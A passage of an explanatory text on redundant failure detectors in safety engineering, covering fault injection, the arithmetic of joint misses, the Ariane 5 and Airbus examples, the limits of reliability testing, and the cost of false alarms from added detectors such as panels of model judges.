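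When nobody can write a rule that identifies the right answer, designers can compare two systems and react to a disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe how two programs on different processors controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither design had to determine which program had failed, because the response was safe whichever program was wrong. A comparison cannot detect an error that both programs make in the same way, and it is much less useful where stopping is dangerous.

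### Testing for independence

Two detectors can look separate on a diagram and still share a time server or a supplier's software library. Engineers can look for such links by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults and recording which detectors react. They might freeze or bias a sensor's readings, delay messages, cut the power to one computer, or put a wrong address in a settings file.

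Suppose they inject 1,000 faults. Detector A misses 50 and detector B misses 40. If the misses are independent, the expected number that both miss is

50 × 40 ÷ 1,000 = 2.

Nogueira and colleagues use the same comparison for programs that fail the same tests. If both detectors actually miss 15 faults, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the engineers should examine those 15 cases one by one. If 12 of them involve a settings file that both detectors read, giving B its own source of addresses could reduce the joint misses from 15 to 3, which is more than any change to either detector's alarm threshold would achieve.

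The comparison assumes that all the faults are equally hard to detect. If a few are very hard, both detectors will miss them even if they share no components. Nogueira and colleagues therefore analyse ordinary and unusual test cases separately. Why both detectors missed a failure makes little difference to the operator, since it goes unnoticed either way, but it matters to the engineer who has to decide what to change.

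The Ariane 5 failure shows why tests should use real equipment and realistic conditions. Engineers simulated the complete flight many times, but they used software to imitate the two inertial reference systems. The specification for the real units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody tested them against it. According to the Inquiry Board, a ground test that fed a real unit simulated acceleration signals based on the predicted flight would have exposed the fault.

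Counting alarms from normal operation cannot reveal a blind spot that both detectors share. Suppose detector A catches 90 real failures, detector B catches 80, and 72 of these are the same failures. B has caught 80 per cent of the failures A caught. If B also caught 80 per cent of all failures, there would be 100 in total, and the detectors would have missed only two. But the counts would be the same if there were another 20 failures that neither can detect. The company can find those 20 only through another source, such as customer complaints or a thorough audit of randomly chosen operations that raised no alarm.

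Testing cannot establish very low rates of joint failure. If 1,000 injected faults produce no joint misses, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent. To support a joint miss rate of 0.01 per cent for two independent detectors, engineers would need about 30,000 injected faults with no joint misses. For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual limit is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify an assumption of independence at that level.

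### When imperfect independence is enough

A partly independent detector is still useful. In the arithmetic above, two detectors that share a tenth of their misses together miss only about a ninth as many failures as one. Voting in groups of three cut failures by a factor of about 17 in Knight and Leveson's experiment and by a factor of three with coding agents. A company that waited for perfect independence would give up these reductions.

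The value of another detector depends largely on how often it raises false alarms. In the earlier example, one detector catches 99 failures in a million operations and raises 9,999 false alarms, about 100 for each failure it catches. Adding a similar detector that shares a tenth of its errors with the first, and letting either one raise the alarm, catches 0.89 more failures but raises 8,918 more false alarms, or about 10,000 for each extra failure caught. This makes sense only if a missed failure is more than 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, which may be true for a radiation therapy machine but is very unlikely for a monthly sales report. If the added detector raised a false alarm only once in 10,000 operations, there would be about 110 more false alarms for each extra failure caught. Direct queries of a changed system can often be that precise, which is another reason to prefer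 them to a second opinion from a model.

How designers combine the detectors matters too. In one of Kohli's tests, the best single judge was right 84.2 per cent of the time and the nine-judge panel only 77.7 per cent. A panel can still be useful if designers send the cases its judges disagree on to a person instead of settling them by a vote.

An additional detector can also make a system less safe if people rely on it too much. Supporters of N-version programming once suggested that each version could have less testing because the vote would catch the errors. Suppose a company applies this to its detectors and replaces one that misses 1 per cent of failures with two cheaper ones that each miss 10 per cent. If their misses were independent, the pair would also miss 1 per cent. If a tenth of the misses share a cause, the pair will miss

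0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 per cent, nearly twice as many as the single detector it replaced.
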